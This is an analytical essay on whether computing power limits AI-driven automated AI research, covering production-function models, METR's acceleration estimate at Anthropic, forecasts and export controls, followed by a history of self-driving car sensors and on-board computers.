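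The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends just as much on the choice of reference model. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by 63% every year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so measured against those there is no progress. A forecaster who extends the LSTM trend would expect future gains that companies already have.

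Forecasts of AI progress depend partly on what would happen if one input stopped growing. Forethought estimated this for compute, using figures from an earlier version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues. With the actual growth in compute, algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling every 13 months. Almost all of that smaller gain came from the switch to the transformer, a one-time change. But larger computers may make new kinds of improvement possible, so past gains at a fixed scale are an uncertain guide to future ones, including those that automated research might find.

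Efficiency trends also omit the progress that first makes an ability possible. OpenAI's image-recognition study found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, but it did not try to measure the progress that AlexNet itself represented. The first successful method may reduce the compute an ability needs from a "totally infeasible" amount to a merely large one, and there is no earlier program to compare it with. Claims about hardware limits are usually about abilities that no machine has yet, and efficiency trends are least informative about those.

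## Computing power as a limit on advanced AI

AI companies now use AI for part of their own research. If AI eventually does all of it, a company could have the equivalent of millions of researchers, but not millions of times as many chips. The current hardware claim is that a shortage of chips would then hold back progress, because running experiments and training new models both require them. The opposing sufficiency claim is that AI researchers could greatly improve AI on the chips a company already has. Better algorithms would produce better AI researchers, which would find still better algorithms, a process called a *software intelligence explosion*.

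Past gains in algorithmic efficiency cannot settle the dispute, because research labour and computing power grew together. People on both sides have therefore used a formula from economics to estimate what would happen if only labour grew.

### A ceiling on the pace of research

The formula is a *production function with constant elasticity of substitution*:

Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Economists use a production function to calculate output (Y) from machinery (K) and labour (L). For AI research, Y is the pace at which algorithms improve, K is experiment compute, and L is research labour by people or AI systems. We measure each as a multiple of its present value, so all three equal 1 today. The number a is the weight on compute. If a is 0.5, then 1% more compute currently speeds up research by about 0.5%.

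The parameter ρ (rho) determines how well one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is negative, the elasticity is below 1, and a shortage of one input limits output no matter how much of the other is available.

Suppose K stays at 1 while L grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, and the formula reduces to Y = a^(1/ρ). With a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, this is 0.5⁻⁵ = 32, so research could become at most 32 times as fast, however many AI researchers a company had. With ρ = −1, the limit is only 2. The table gives the pace of research for several values of ρ, with a = 0.5 and no extra compute.

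| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

With ten times the labour, the results are all between 1.8 and 3.2, so the early stages of automation would provide little evidence about the ceiling. The ceiling also depends heavily on a, the weight on compute. Raising a from a half to two-thirds lowers the ceiling for ρ = −0.2 from 32 to 7.6.

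### The case for a tight limit

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* takes its main figure from American manufacturing, where one study put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling just below 6. Epoch AI concluded that a software-only acceleration would end before algorithms became even ten times as efficient.

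The ceiling alone does not imply that the acceleration will fade. If efficiency normally triples every year, research at six times the normal pace would improve it 3⁶ = 729-fold in a year. The acceleration fades only if new ideas also become harder to find, so that the same research effort produces smaller and smaller gains.

In 2025, Epoch AI gave two further reasons to expect computing power to be a limit. Among the kinds of software it had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest improvement in algorithms, each about three- to fourfold a year. Researchers had also automated much of their programming, first with software libraries and then with language models, but progress had not accelerated dramatically. Epoch AI admitted that all the evidence was of low quality. Nobody had a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research itself.

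Later that year, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used the growth of AI companies to estimate the *returns to research*. If doubling all the inputs doubles algorithmic efficiency, the returns are 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, they are 2. When AI does the research, returns above 1 make progress self-sustaining, because each improvement adds enough research effort to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next one.

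Ho and Whitfill estimated that OpenAI's compute had grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while algorithmic efficiency had grown threefold. They gave compute a weight of about two-thirds, roughly its share of research spending. Dividing the growth in efficiency by the weighted growth in compute and staff, all in natural logarithms, gives returns of 1.1 / (⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85), or about 0.96. If the stock of chips is fixed, however, AI can add only labour, which has a weight of one-third, so the returns fall to about 0.3.

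Ho and Whitfill set ρ to 0, the bottom row of the table, so this result does not depend on a hard ceiling. It also does not depend much on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold, the returns with fixed compute would still be only about 0.7. The result depends more on the weight on compute, which comes from the assumption that companies divide their budgets efficiently and describes how they do research now, when labour is scarce.

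### The case for a looser limit

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. Economists' estimates for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15, but he doubts that they apply. The estimates typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two. An intelligence explosion would multiply that ratio many thousands of times, a range over which nobody has tested the formula.

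Most of those estimates also cover short periods. A factory that suddenly gets more workers has nowhere to put them, but over decades an economy reorganises to use extra labour. A ρ of about 0 fits long-run growth well. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work within days or weeks.

The estimates also count only additional workers, but automated researchers could be smarter as well as more numerous. Eight AI researchers were asked how much faster progress would be if all their colleagues were as good as the company's best, and their median guess was six times faster. The manufacturing figure implies that adding any number of researchers could achieve at most about the same speed-up. This is only a guess by eight people, but it illustrates why Davidson finds ceilings below 10 implausible.

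He lists ways for abundant labour to save compute. Researchers could run smaller experiments, choose them more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and make all the software run faster. A washing-machine factory can't save resources by running smaller experiments. Some methods of improving AI, such as building better tools around an existing model, may need few large experiments. The formula assumes that the scarcest input limits research, but a company needs only one of these approaches to work.

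The main dispute is over how large the experiments have to be. As algorithms become more efficient, a given chip can run more experiments at the same level of ability. A sceptic can reply that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, and that these do not come to need less computing power because the largest runs keep growing. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so people have been able to run fewer and fewer experiments near that size, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

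The measurements by Gundlach and colleagues support both sides. Small networks were enough to show the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM, but extrapolating that result to the largest models gave a very wide range of estimates. Someone would still have to run a large model to find out which estimate was right.

Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%, even allowing for limited compute. He defined such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. Epoch AI considers such an event unlikely, which is consistent with most of that range.

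### Four laboratories and two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used changes in prices to try to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers at AI companies. This elasticity is the percentage increase in compute per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute can easily replace researchers, a company minimizing its costs should have responded by buying much more compute per employee.

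The data were 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Compute per employee had risen steeply, which gave an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58. At that value, labour could easily replace compute, and compute would not put a ceiling on progress.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced the amount of research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, which they calculated by dividing research compute by the compute needed to train the company's models that year. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

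The two versions give different answers because they measure the price of compute differently. One uses the price of a FLOP, which fell, so companies appear to have replaced expensive staff with cheap compute. The other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose even relative to wages because frontier models grew so quickly. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as we would expect if they needed those experiments and could not replace them with staff.

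Neither answer is reliable, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They took a report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Every laboratory in their data therefore always has enough research compute for exactly a third of a frontier experiment, which makes it very hard to learn what more experiments would do. The ratio may also be very inaccurate. Josh You of Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took only about 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development that year, although the two sources may define research and training differently.

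The first version depends less on this assumption. But adding training compute to the equation completely changed the result, when it should have had no effect if that version were correct.

### Feedback on a fixed stock of chips

The ceiling in the first formula applies at a single moment, but an intelligence explosion is a process in which each improvement affects the next. To represent this, Whitfill and Wu write the growth of algorithmic efficiency, A, as

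dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

where F is the production function and θ is a constant. If φ (phi) is below 1, proportional improvements get harder to find as algorithms improve. If λ (lambda) is below 1, researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work.

If the researchers are AI systems running on a fixed number of chips, doubling the efficiency of algorithms lets the same chips run twice as many of them, so L grows in proportion to A. If the elasticity is below 1 and K does not change, F approaches its ceiling. Progress can then accelerate without limit only if φ is above 1, but in that case human researchers alone could also have produced an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

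Davidson argues that experiments need less compute as algorithms become more efficient. If doubling efficiency doubles the number of useful experiments, both inputs grow in proportion to A, and so does F. An explosion then requires only that φ + λ exceed 1, even if labour cannot replace compute at all. Earlier studies of software found this possible, though their evidence was mixed. But if useful experiments must stay near the frontier, greater efficiency doesn't increase their number, because it raises the standard for a frontier model by the same factor. The size of a useful experiment may therefore matter more than the elasticity.

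*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) multiplies three numbers: the returns to research, the increase in research effort from a more able AI, and the increase in AI ability from more efficient algorithms. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without more people or chips.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI ability by combining scores from many tests. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points on this index. The returns to research are assumed to be 1, because efficiency and research inputs both grew roughly threefold a year. With these figures, progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point of ability raises research effort by at least 15%.

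To see how close companies were to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff had reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it applies to people's work rather than to research as a whole, which also needs compute.

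The conclusion is still fragile. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Ho estimated in 2026, and the other figures stay the same, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, below 9%. The average may also hide a recent change. If the first eight points contributed nothing to productivity and the last eight contributed everything, the recent gain would be 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues themselves think the effect has been growing.

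Their appendix describes an extreme case in which a lack of compute could still stop progress. Suppose ability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and A, the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms help until A reaches T. After that, ability stays at T² until the company gets more chips. The transformer's advantage at large scale suggests a milder version of this. But companies may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have them. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have had a reason to look for different algorithms.

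AI could also be held back by a lack of ideas. In one test, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human enthusiasts compete. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but after a few thousand dollars' worth of computation, spending more hardly helped, apparently because they had used up the easy improvements. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of improvement, but people kept finding more.

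### Measured acceleration at Anthropic

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has made the most detailed outside study of a laboratory that uses AI in its research. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026, examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4.

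METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. Outsiders cannot fully check these judgements because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The measurements also come largely from tasks with clear answers.

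Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that METR's explanation of the acceleration leaves out the growth of research compute. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to give them more compute for testing their ideas. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling the pace through labour alone would take 3.5 times as much effective labour. Doubling both labour and compute would also double the pace, with compute accounting for 45% of the gain. After accounting for the growth in compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

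The objection is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because experiments use a different part of the compute budget. But how much of the gain to credit to compute is partly a matter of definition. If Anthropic bought more compute because AI had made it more useful, AI also caused some of the gain that Tadepalli credits to compute.

Even METR's full estimate does little to settle the dispute about ceilings, because a 1.9-fold acceleration is below the limit in every row of the table, including the row with a limit of 2. Anthropic's compute also grew during the period, so the figure does not show what AI researchers could do with a fixed stock of chips.

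### The forecast of November 2026

METR's report quickly changed one prominent forecast. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", predicts when companies will have a *superhuman AI researcher*, roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI, even if those humans were the best in the world. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had barely changed the forecast dates in August. At that time Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected a superhuman AI researcher soonest of the group, gave only a 50% chance of one before 2029.

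By 10 November, all the forecasters expected it in 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. They named METR's report as the biggest reason for the change. From the doubled pace and the 80% share, they calculated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would have. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance by November.

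The group used several methods. Extending the recent growth in AI's *research taste*, its ability to choose good experiments, gave July or September 2027. Employees' reports of their own productivity pointed to mid-2028, and Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it had automated pointed to late 2027. The group also ran its existing computer model and kept only the runs in which AI had produced a 1.7-fold acceleration by November 2026. Half of those runs produced a superhuman researcher by February 2027.

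These methods are less independent than they seem, because several rely on data from Anthropic and the computer model uses METR's estimate as an input. Crediting AI with 80% of the 1.4-fold acceleration that METR found across all companies gives a speed-up of about 1.3. Tadepalli's share gives less than 1.5. Either figure would be much less surprising and would weaken the forecasters' reason for moving their dates so far.

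The forecast also assumes that companies will not deliberately slow down, which is already doubtful. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a news report from late November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model because of concerns about safety and self-improvement. If no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, such delays could be the reason, so its absence would not prove that compute was the obstacle.

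### What slower growth in compute would do

Assuming that compute is the limit leads to a very different forecast. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures progress by METR's *time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

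In the model, AI ability depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve only through the compute used for experiments, so adding researchers, human or artificial, makes no difference. Since the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional. If compute grew half as fast, the time horizon would double every 14 months.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. AI would then complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years.

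They also checked part of the model against two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family were trained with much the same methods but different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose in nearly a straight line with training compute, at a similar rate in both families. This supports the assumed link between compute and ability, but it doesn't test the assumption that research labour has no effect. That assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start.

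Anthropic's acceleration is a better test of that assumption. If ability grew twice as fast while total compute for research and training grew at its old rate, the model is wrong. If total compute grew much faster, as Tadepalli's argument suggests it may have, the model could still be right. Anthropic has the figures but has not published them.

### Export controls as a partial test

American restrictions on chip exports come closer to an experiment, because they reduced some laboratories' access to compute for reasons unrelated to their research. In October 2022 the United States stopped Nvidia from selling its best data-centre chips to China. Nvidia then designed the H800 for Chinese customers. The H800 did AI calculations as fast as the restricted H100 but exchanged data with neighbouring chips at less than half the speed. In October 2023 the United States stopped sales of the H800 to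 China too.

DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta had used more than eleven times as much for Llama 3.1 405B a few months earlier, and V3 matched or beat that model on most of the tests DeepSeek published. DeepSeek's engineers stored many numbers in only 8 bits and reserved part of each chip for managing the slow connections between chips. They built a leading open model despite the shortage, which gave them a reason to find more efficient methods.

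Chips still mattered to DeepSeek. The widely quoted cost of $5.6 million covered only the final training run and left out the earlier research and experiments. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

By late 2026 the gap between Chinese and American models was still small. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. It was the best open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, although Amazon can buy any chips it likes. Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity.

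If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, a three-month lag corresponds to only a 1.8-fold difference in effective compute. The leading American companies probably have a larger advantage in chips than that, so Chinese laboratories must be making up the difference in other ways. They might have better algorithms, but other explanations are at least as plausible.

One way a laboratory with few chips can keep up is distillation, which means training on the outputs of a competitor's stronger model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A laboratory that does this benefits from the compute its competitor used for training and experiments. Distillation can explain how a laboratory with few chips stays close behind the leader, but not how it could take the lead. Published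 research also reduces the compute a follower needs, since it does not have to repeat the failed experiments.

Chinese companies could also get around the restrictions by legally renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. PBS News reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing in December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers with the company's chips. We therefore don't know how much compute the Chinese laboratories had. The comparison also covers only released models, and the leading American companies have stronger unreleased ones.

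A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 may provide a better test. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *The Business Times* reported, from unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. Moonshot knows its own needs better than outsiders do, but this is a prediction, and a company that wants the rule relaxed has reason to exaggerate the harm. American companies are also trying to stop distillation, so if Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible.

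### The likeness to Moravec's argument

The earlier hardware claim most like this one is Moravec's argument that AI researchers needed more computing power to try out ideas. His model of 1,000 researchers already included both inputs of the economists' formula. He thought ten people with supercomputers would make too few attempts, and today's sceptics think millions of AIs doing research with too few chips would also make too few.

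The current claim is better supported than Moravec's in one respect, because language models have improved with training compute over many orders of magnitude, much as chess programs did before Deep Blue. When Moravec asked for a million times more computing power, no vision program was improving steadily as computers got faster. The language model trend is good evidence that more chips would help, but it does not show that progress would stall without them.

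The current claim is also harder to refute. Moravec named a computing speed, so his claim could be checked when computers reached it. Today's dispute is about how fast AI will improve, and a sceptic can accept a tenfold acceleration and still expect a limit of thirtyfold. The human researchers Moravec wrote about did not need computing power to think, but AI systems that do research run on the same kind of chips as their experiments, so a company has to divide its compute between the two. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The formula treats labour and compute as separate inputs, but when AI does the research, increasing one can reduce the other.

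Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then compare the teams' progress. Companies could do this more cheaply by varying only the amount of AI labour, or by asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Ho and Whitfill also want tests of whether discoveries made in small training runs still work in the largest ones. Only the few companies that can afford a frontier training run could do those tests in full.

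## Self-driving cars, their sensors and on-board computers

In 1987, a van in Germany drove itself along an empty motorway at 96 km/h, while the test vehicle of DARPA's Strategic Computing program was following a road at about 20 km/h. Ernst Dickmanns and his group at the Bundeswehr University in Munich had equipped the van with video cameras and a small set of 16-bit Intel processors, each running fewer than a million instructions a second. DARPA had estimated that vision for driving at up to 60 km/h would take at least 10 billion instructions a second, roughly a thousand times what the van had. The van's task was easier, because a motorway has painted lines and gentle bends, and DARPA wanted a vehicle that could also handle obstacles and open country. But Dickmanns had also found a way to follow a road with much less computation.

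### Steering by camera

Dickmanns's program kept a mathematical model of the road ahead and of the van's motion. About twelve times a second, it used the model to predict where the edges of the lane would appear in the next picture, and searched only small windows around those places. It then used any difference between the prediction and the picture to correct the model. Like Harpy's beam search, this let the program ignore most of its input.

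In 1995 the group's later car, a Mercedes with a few dozen processors, travelled more than 1,600 km between Bavaria and Denmark in ordinary traffic. It drove about 95% of the distance itself and reached 175 km/h. The longest stretch without human help was 158 km, but on average the driver had to intervene about every 9 km.

At Carnegie Mellon University, Dean Pomerleau trained a neural network to steer the Navlab, a converted van. The network took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and chose among 30 steering directions. It had four hidden units and only about 4,000 parameters, and it learned from a few minutes of human driving. Because a good driver provides no examples of recovering from a drift off the road, Pomerleau created them by shifting the images sideways. The network drove a later vehicle at up to 55 mph.

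Pomerleau and Todd Jochem crossed the United States in 1995 in a minivan that steered itself for 98.2% of 2,849 miles, while they worked the pedals. Their new program tried different guesses for how sharply the road curved, straightened the camera image to match each one, and kept the guess that best lined up the lane markings. It ran on a portable workstation of about 60 MIPS, not far below the 100 MIPS that Moravec associated with following a road.

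These percentages make the cars look closer to driving themselves than they were. In the American cities where driverless taxis now operate, human drivers have about four injury crashes per million miles, or one every 400,000 km. That is more than 40,000 times the distance a car covers if it needs help every 9 km. Most interventions would not have ended in a crash, so the true gap was smaller but still enormous. The computers of 1995 could steer a car, but nobody knew whether better computers, sensors or programs would make the driver unnecessary.

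### The desert races

DARPA came close to running an experiment on whether hardware or algorithms held back self-driving cars. In March 2004 it offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle crossed 142 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest without human help. Fifteen vehicles started and none finished. The one that got farthest, Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm, got stuck on an embankment after 7.4 miles. In October 2005 DARPA held a second race over 132 miles, with a $2 million prize. Five vehicles finished, four of them within the ten-hour limit, and all but one of the 23 starters got farther than Sandstorm had in 2004.

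Processors improved only slightly in those nineteen months. Most of the leading teams in both races also used the same kind of sensor, an industrial *lidar*, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. The second course was different and perhaps easier, and teams had learned from the first one, so comparing the races doesn't isolate a single cause, though the winners' paper comes closer to doing so.

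Stanford's car, Stanley, won in just under seven hours. Sebastian Thrun and his colleagues described the car in 2006 as the result of treating autonomous driving mainly as a software problem. Five laser scanners on the roof scanned the ground ahead, and the program checked for sudden changes in height. On a bumpy road, a small error in the car's estimated tilt makes the program detect obstacles that do not exist. An error of half a degree shifts the measured height of a point 30 metres away by 26 centimetres, the height of a dangerous rock. In the team's test, this simple method marked 12.6% of drivable ground as blocked.

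The team kept the same scanners but changed the program that interpreted their data. The new program calculated the uncertainty in each height, including the error that built up between scans, and reported an obstacle only if the difference between heights was too large to be explained by that error. To set the program's parameters, the team had a person drive the car across the desert, and the program treated everything under the wheels as drivable. False obstacles fell to 0.002% of the drivable ground, about one six-thousandth of the previous figure.

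A camera also helped Stanley. The lasers detected obstacles reliably only to about 22 metres, which was enough for 25 mph, but the team thought it would need 35 mph. The program therefore recorded the colour of the ground that the lasers had shown to be safe and searched the camera image for similar ground farther ahead. Finishing within the time limit required an average of only 13 mph, so Stanley might well have finished without the camera, though perhaps not first. The fourth-place vehicle, a Ford that staff of a Louisiana insurance company had helped to build, relied mainly on two laser scanners. Lidar was therefore needed, but most teams in 2004 already had it and lacked software and testing instead.

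The third race, in November 2007, took place on the streets of a disused air base in California, with other cars and traffic rules. Many teams had a new $75,000 (approximately) sensor by Velodyne, a company whose founder, David Hall, had entered the desert races. It spun 64 lasers on the roof about ten times a second and measured around a million points a second in every direction. Five of the six vehicles that finished carried it. Virginia Tech's car came third using several simpler scanners instead, so the new sensor was very convenient but not required.

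### What each sensor measures

A lidar sends out a pulse of light and times the reflection, which takes 200 billionths of a second to return from an object 30 metres away. It measures distances to within a few centimetres, by day or night. Fog, heavy rain and dust scatter the light, dark surfaces reflect little of it, and a lidar cannot detect whether a traffic light is red.

Radar does the same with radio waves, which pass through fog and dust. It also measures speed directly, because waves that bounce off an approaching object return at a slightly different frequency. But traditional car radar gives a coarse picture. It may not separate a car stopped under a bridge from the bridge itself, and a program that brakes for every stationary echo will also brake for bridges.

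Cameras show colour, writing and fine detail, and they are cheap. They struggle with darkness and glare, and they do not measure distance at all. A program has to work it out, for instance from the small shift in an object's position between two cameras. If the cameras are *B* metres apart, each has a focal length of *f* pixels, and the program measures the shift with an error of *e* pixels, the error in a distance *Z* is roughly

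*Z*² × *e* / (*f* × *B*).

When distance is estimated from two cameras 30 centimetres apart, with a focal length of 2,000 pixels and an error of a quarter of a pixel in matching their images, the estimate is off by about 4 centimetres at 10 metres but by over 4 metres at 100 metres. A neural network can also estimate distance from movement and from the usual size of things, as people do with one eye closed. This helps a good deal, but it can fail on a kind of object that was not in the network's training data.

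### Lidar against cameras

Scott Miller, who was responsible for integrating self-driving technology at General Motors, told reporters in 2017 that full autonomy with only cameras and radar was "not physically possible". The usual argument for lidar is more modest. It holds that each type of sensor fails in different conditions, so a car with all of them is less likely to miss something, and that measuring distance is safer than estimating it.

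Tesla took the opposite view. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, called lidar "a fool's errand" in 2019, and the company began removing radar from new cars in 2021. Tesla argued that people drive with their eyes, and that roads, signs and signals are designed for people who can see. It also argued that any self-driving car must be able to interpret camera images, and that lidar adds little once it can. Extra sensors can also conflict with the cameras, and the software must then choose between them. Cost was another objection. Morris (2016), in *Tesla Probably Won't Offer Autonomy Upgrades for Existing Vehicles*, reported that Tesla was charging $8,000 for its self-driving package when analysts estimated that laser-based sensors cost tens or even hundreds of thousands of dollars. That objection has weakened, since the Chinese manufacturer Hesai announced a car lidar for 2025 priced under $200.

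The argument from human drivers is a version of the remote-control test, and the company Vay has run that test in Las Vegas. Since 2024 it has delivered rental cars to customers there with nobody inside, while a driver in an office steers by video. Cameras are therefore enough for ordinary city driving if a human interprets the pictures, but they may not be enough for a program. They also may not be enough for driving more safely than people do, since people crash partly because they fail to see things.

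Crashes provide evidence for both sides. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona at night. Investigators found that the car's radar and lidar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software failed to predict her path. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, discarding her earlier path each time, and it had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. In October 2024 the American road safety regulator began investigating four crashes, one of which had killed a pedestrian, involving Teslas under software control in glare, fog or dust. Critics had expected cameras to fail in those conditions, though better software might have slowed the cars down.

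### Cars with nobody at the wheel

Several companies now carry passengers without a driver.

| Company | Examples of where | Sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo (owned by Google's parent company) | Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles | Cameras, lidar, radar |
| Baidu | Wuhan | Cameras, lidar, radar |
| Pony.ai | Beijing, Guangzhou, Shenzhen | Cameras, lidar, radar |
| Zoox (owned by Amazon) | Las Vegas | Cameras, lidar, radar, heat-sensing cameras |
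| Tesla | Austin | Cameras |

Waymo has the best-documented record. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company's researchers found that they had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and about 80% fewer with any injury, than human drivers in the same cities. The researchers had to adjust the human figures, partly because people don't report every crash, but the difference is too large for a moderate error to explain. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that liability claims for injuries over 25.3 million miles were 92% lower than for human-driven cars.

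Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the car, and in January 2026 it started removing the employee from some rides. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026), a Tencent report on Tesla's results, gives a total of nearly 3.2 million driverless kilometres by the end of September 2026. The distance had grown eightfold in a quarter, and since 3 September the service had included the Cybercab, which Tesla designed for driverless rides.

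Miller's statement was therefore wrong as stated, because cars with only cameras do carry passengers around a city without a driver. But 3.2 million kilometres (2 million miles) is too short a distance to show whether they are as safe as Waymo's cars. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have roughly 0.2 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so over 2 million miles they would be expected to have 0.4, with a two-in-three chance of having none. Crashes of all kinds are more frequent but harder to compare. By January 2026, when employees were still aboard on nearly all trips, Tesla had reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, some of them minor bumps of the kind that human drivers never report.

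Musk's prediction that anyone relying on lidar was "doomed" has fared worse than Miller's. Still, Waymo's record doesn't show how much lidar contributes, because Waymo also has detailed maps, more cameras than Tesla, staff who answer the cars' questions remotely, and many years of practice. Its sixth-generation system has 13 cameras instead of the fifth's 29 and four lidars instead of five, which suggests that the software now needs fewer sensors. One way to measure lidar's contribution would be to run Waymo's software with the lidar switched off and count the additional mistakes. The company may well have done this privately.

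Some of Waymo's most embarrassing failures had little to do with sensors. In December 2025 it recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, which they could presumably detect. Later that month a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights. The cars could presumably detect that too, but many stopped at junctions while they waited for staff to confirm what to do.

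### Tesla's promise about the computer

Tesla's claim about its hardware has been overshadowed by the dispute over lidar, but events have tested it far more clearly. In October 2016 Tesla announced that every car it was making had the hardware to drive itself fully. Fehrenbacher (2016) reported in *Tesla Says All New Cars Now Have Full Self-Driving Tech* that this meant eight cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and a computer 40 times as powerful as the previous one. Musk still needed time to validate the software and get approval from regulators, "but the foundation is laid for the cars to be fully autonomous". He expected a car to drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017.

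This claim that the hardware was sufficient is unusually testable, because it concerned particular computers in particular cars, and customers paid for it. Getting the hardware right mattered a great deal. In the same week, Musk wrote on Twitter that owners of older Teslas could not have the new equipment because the retrofit would cost more than a new car.

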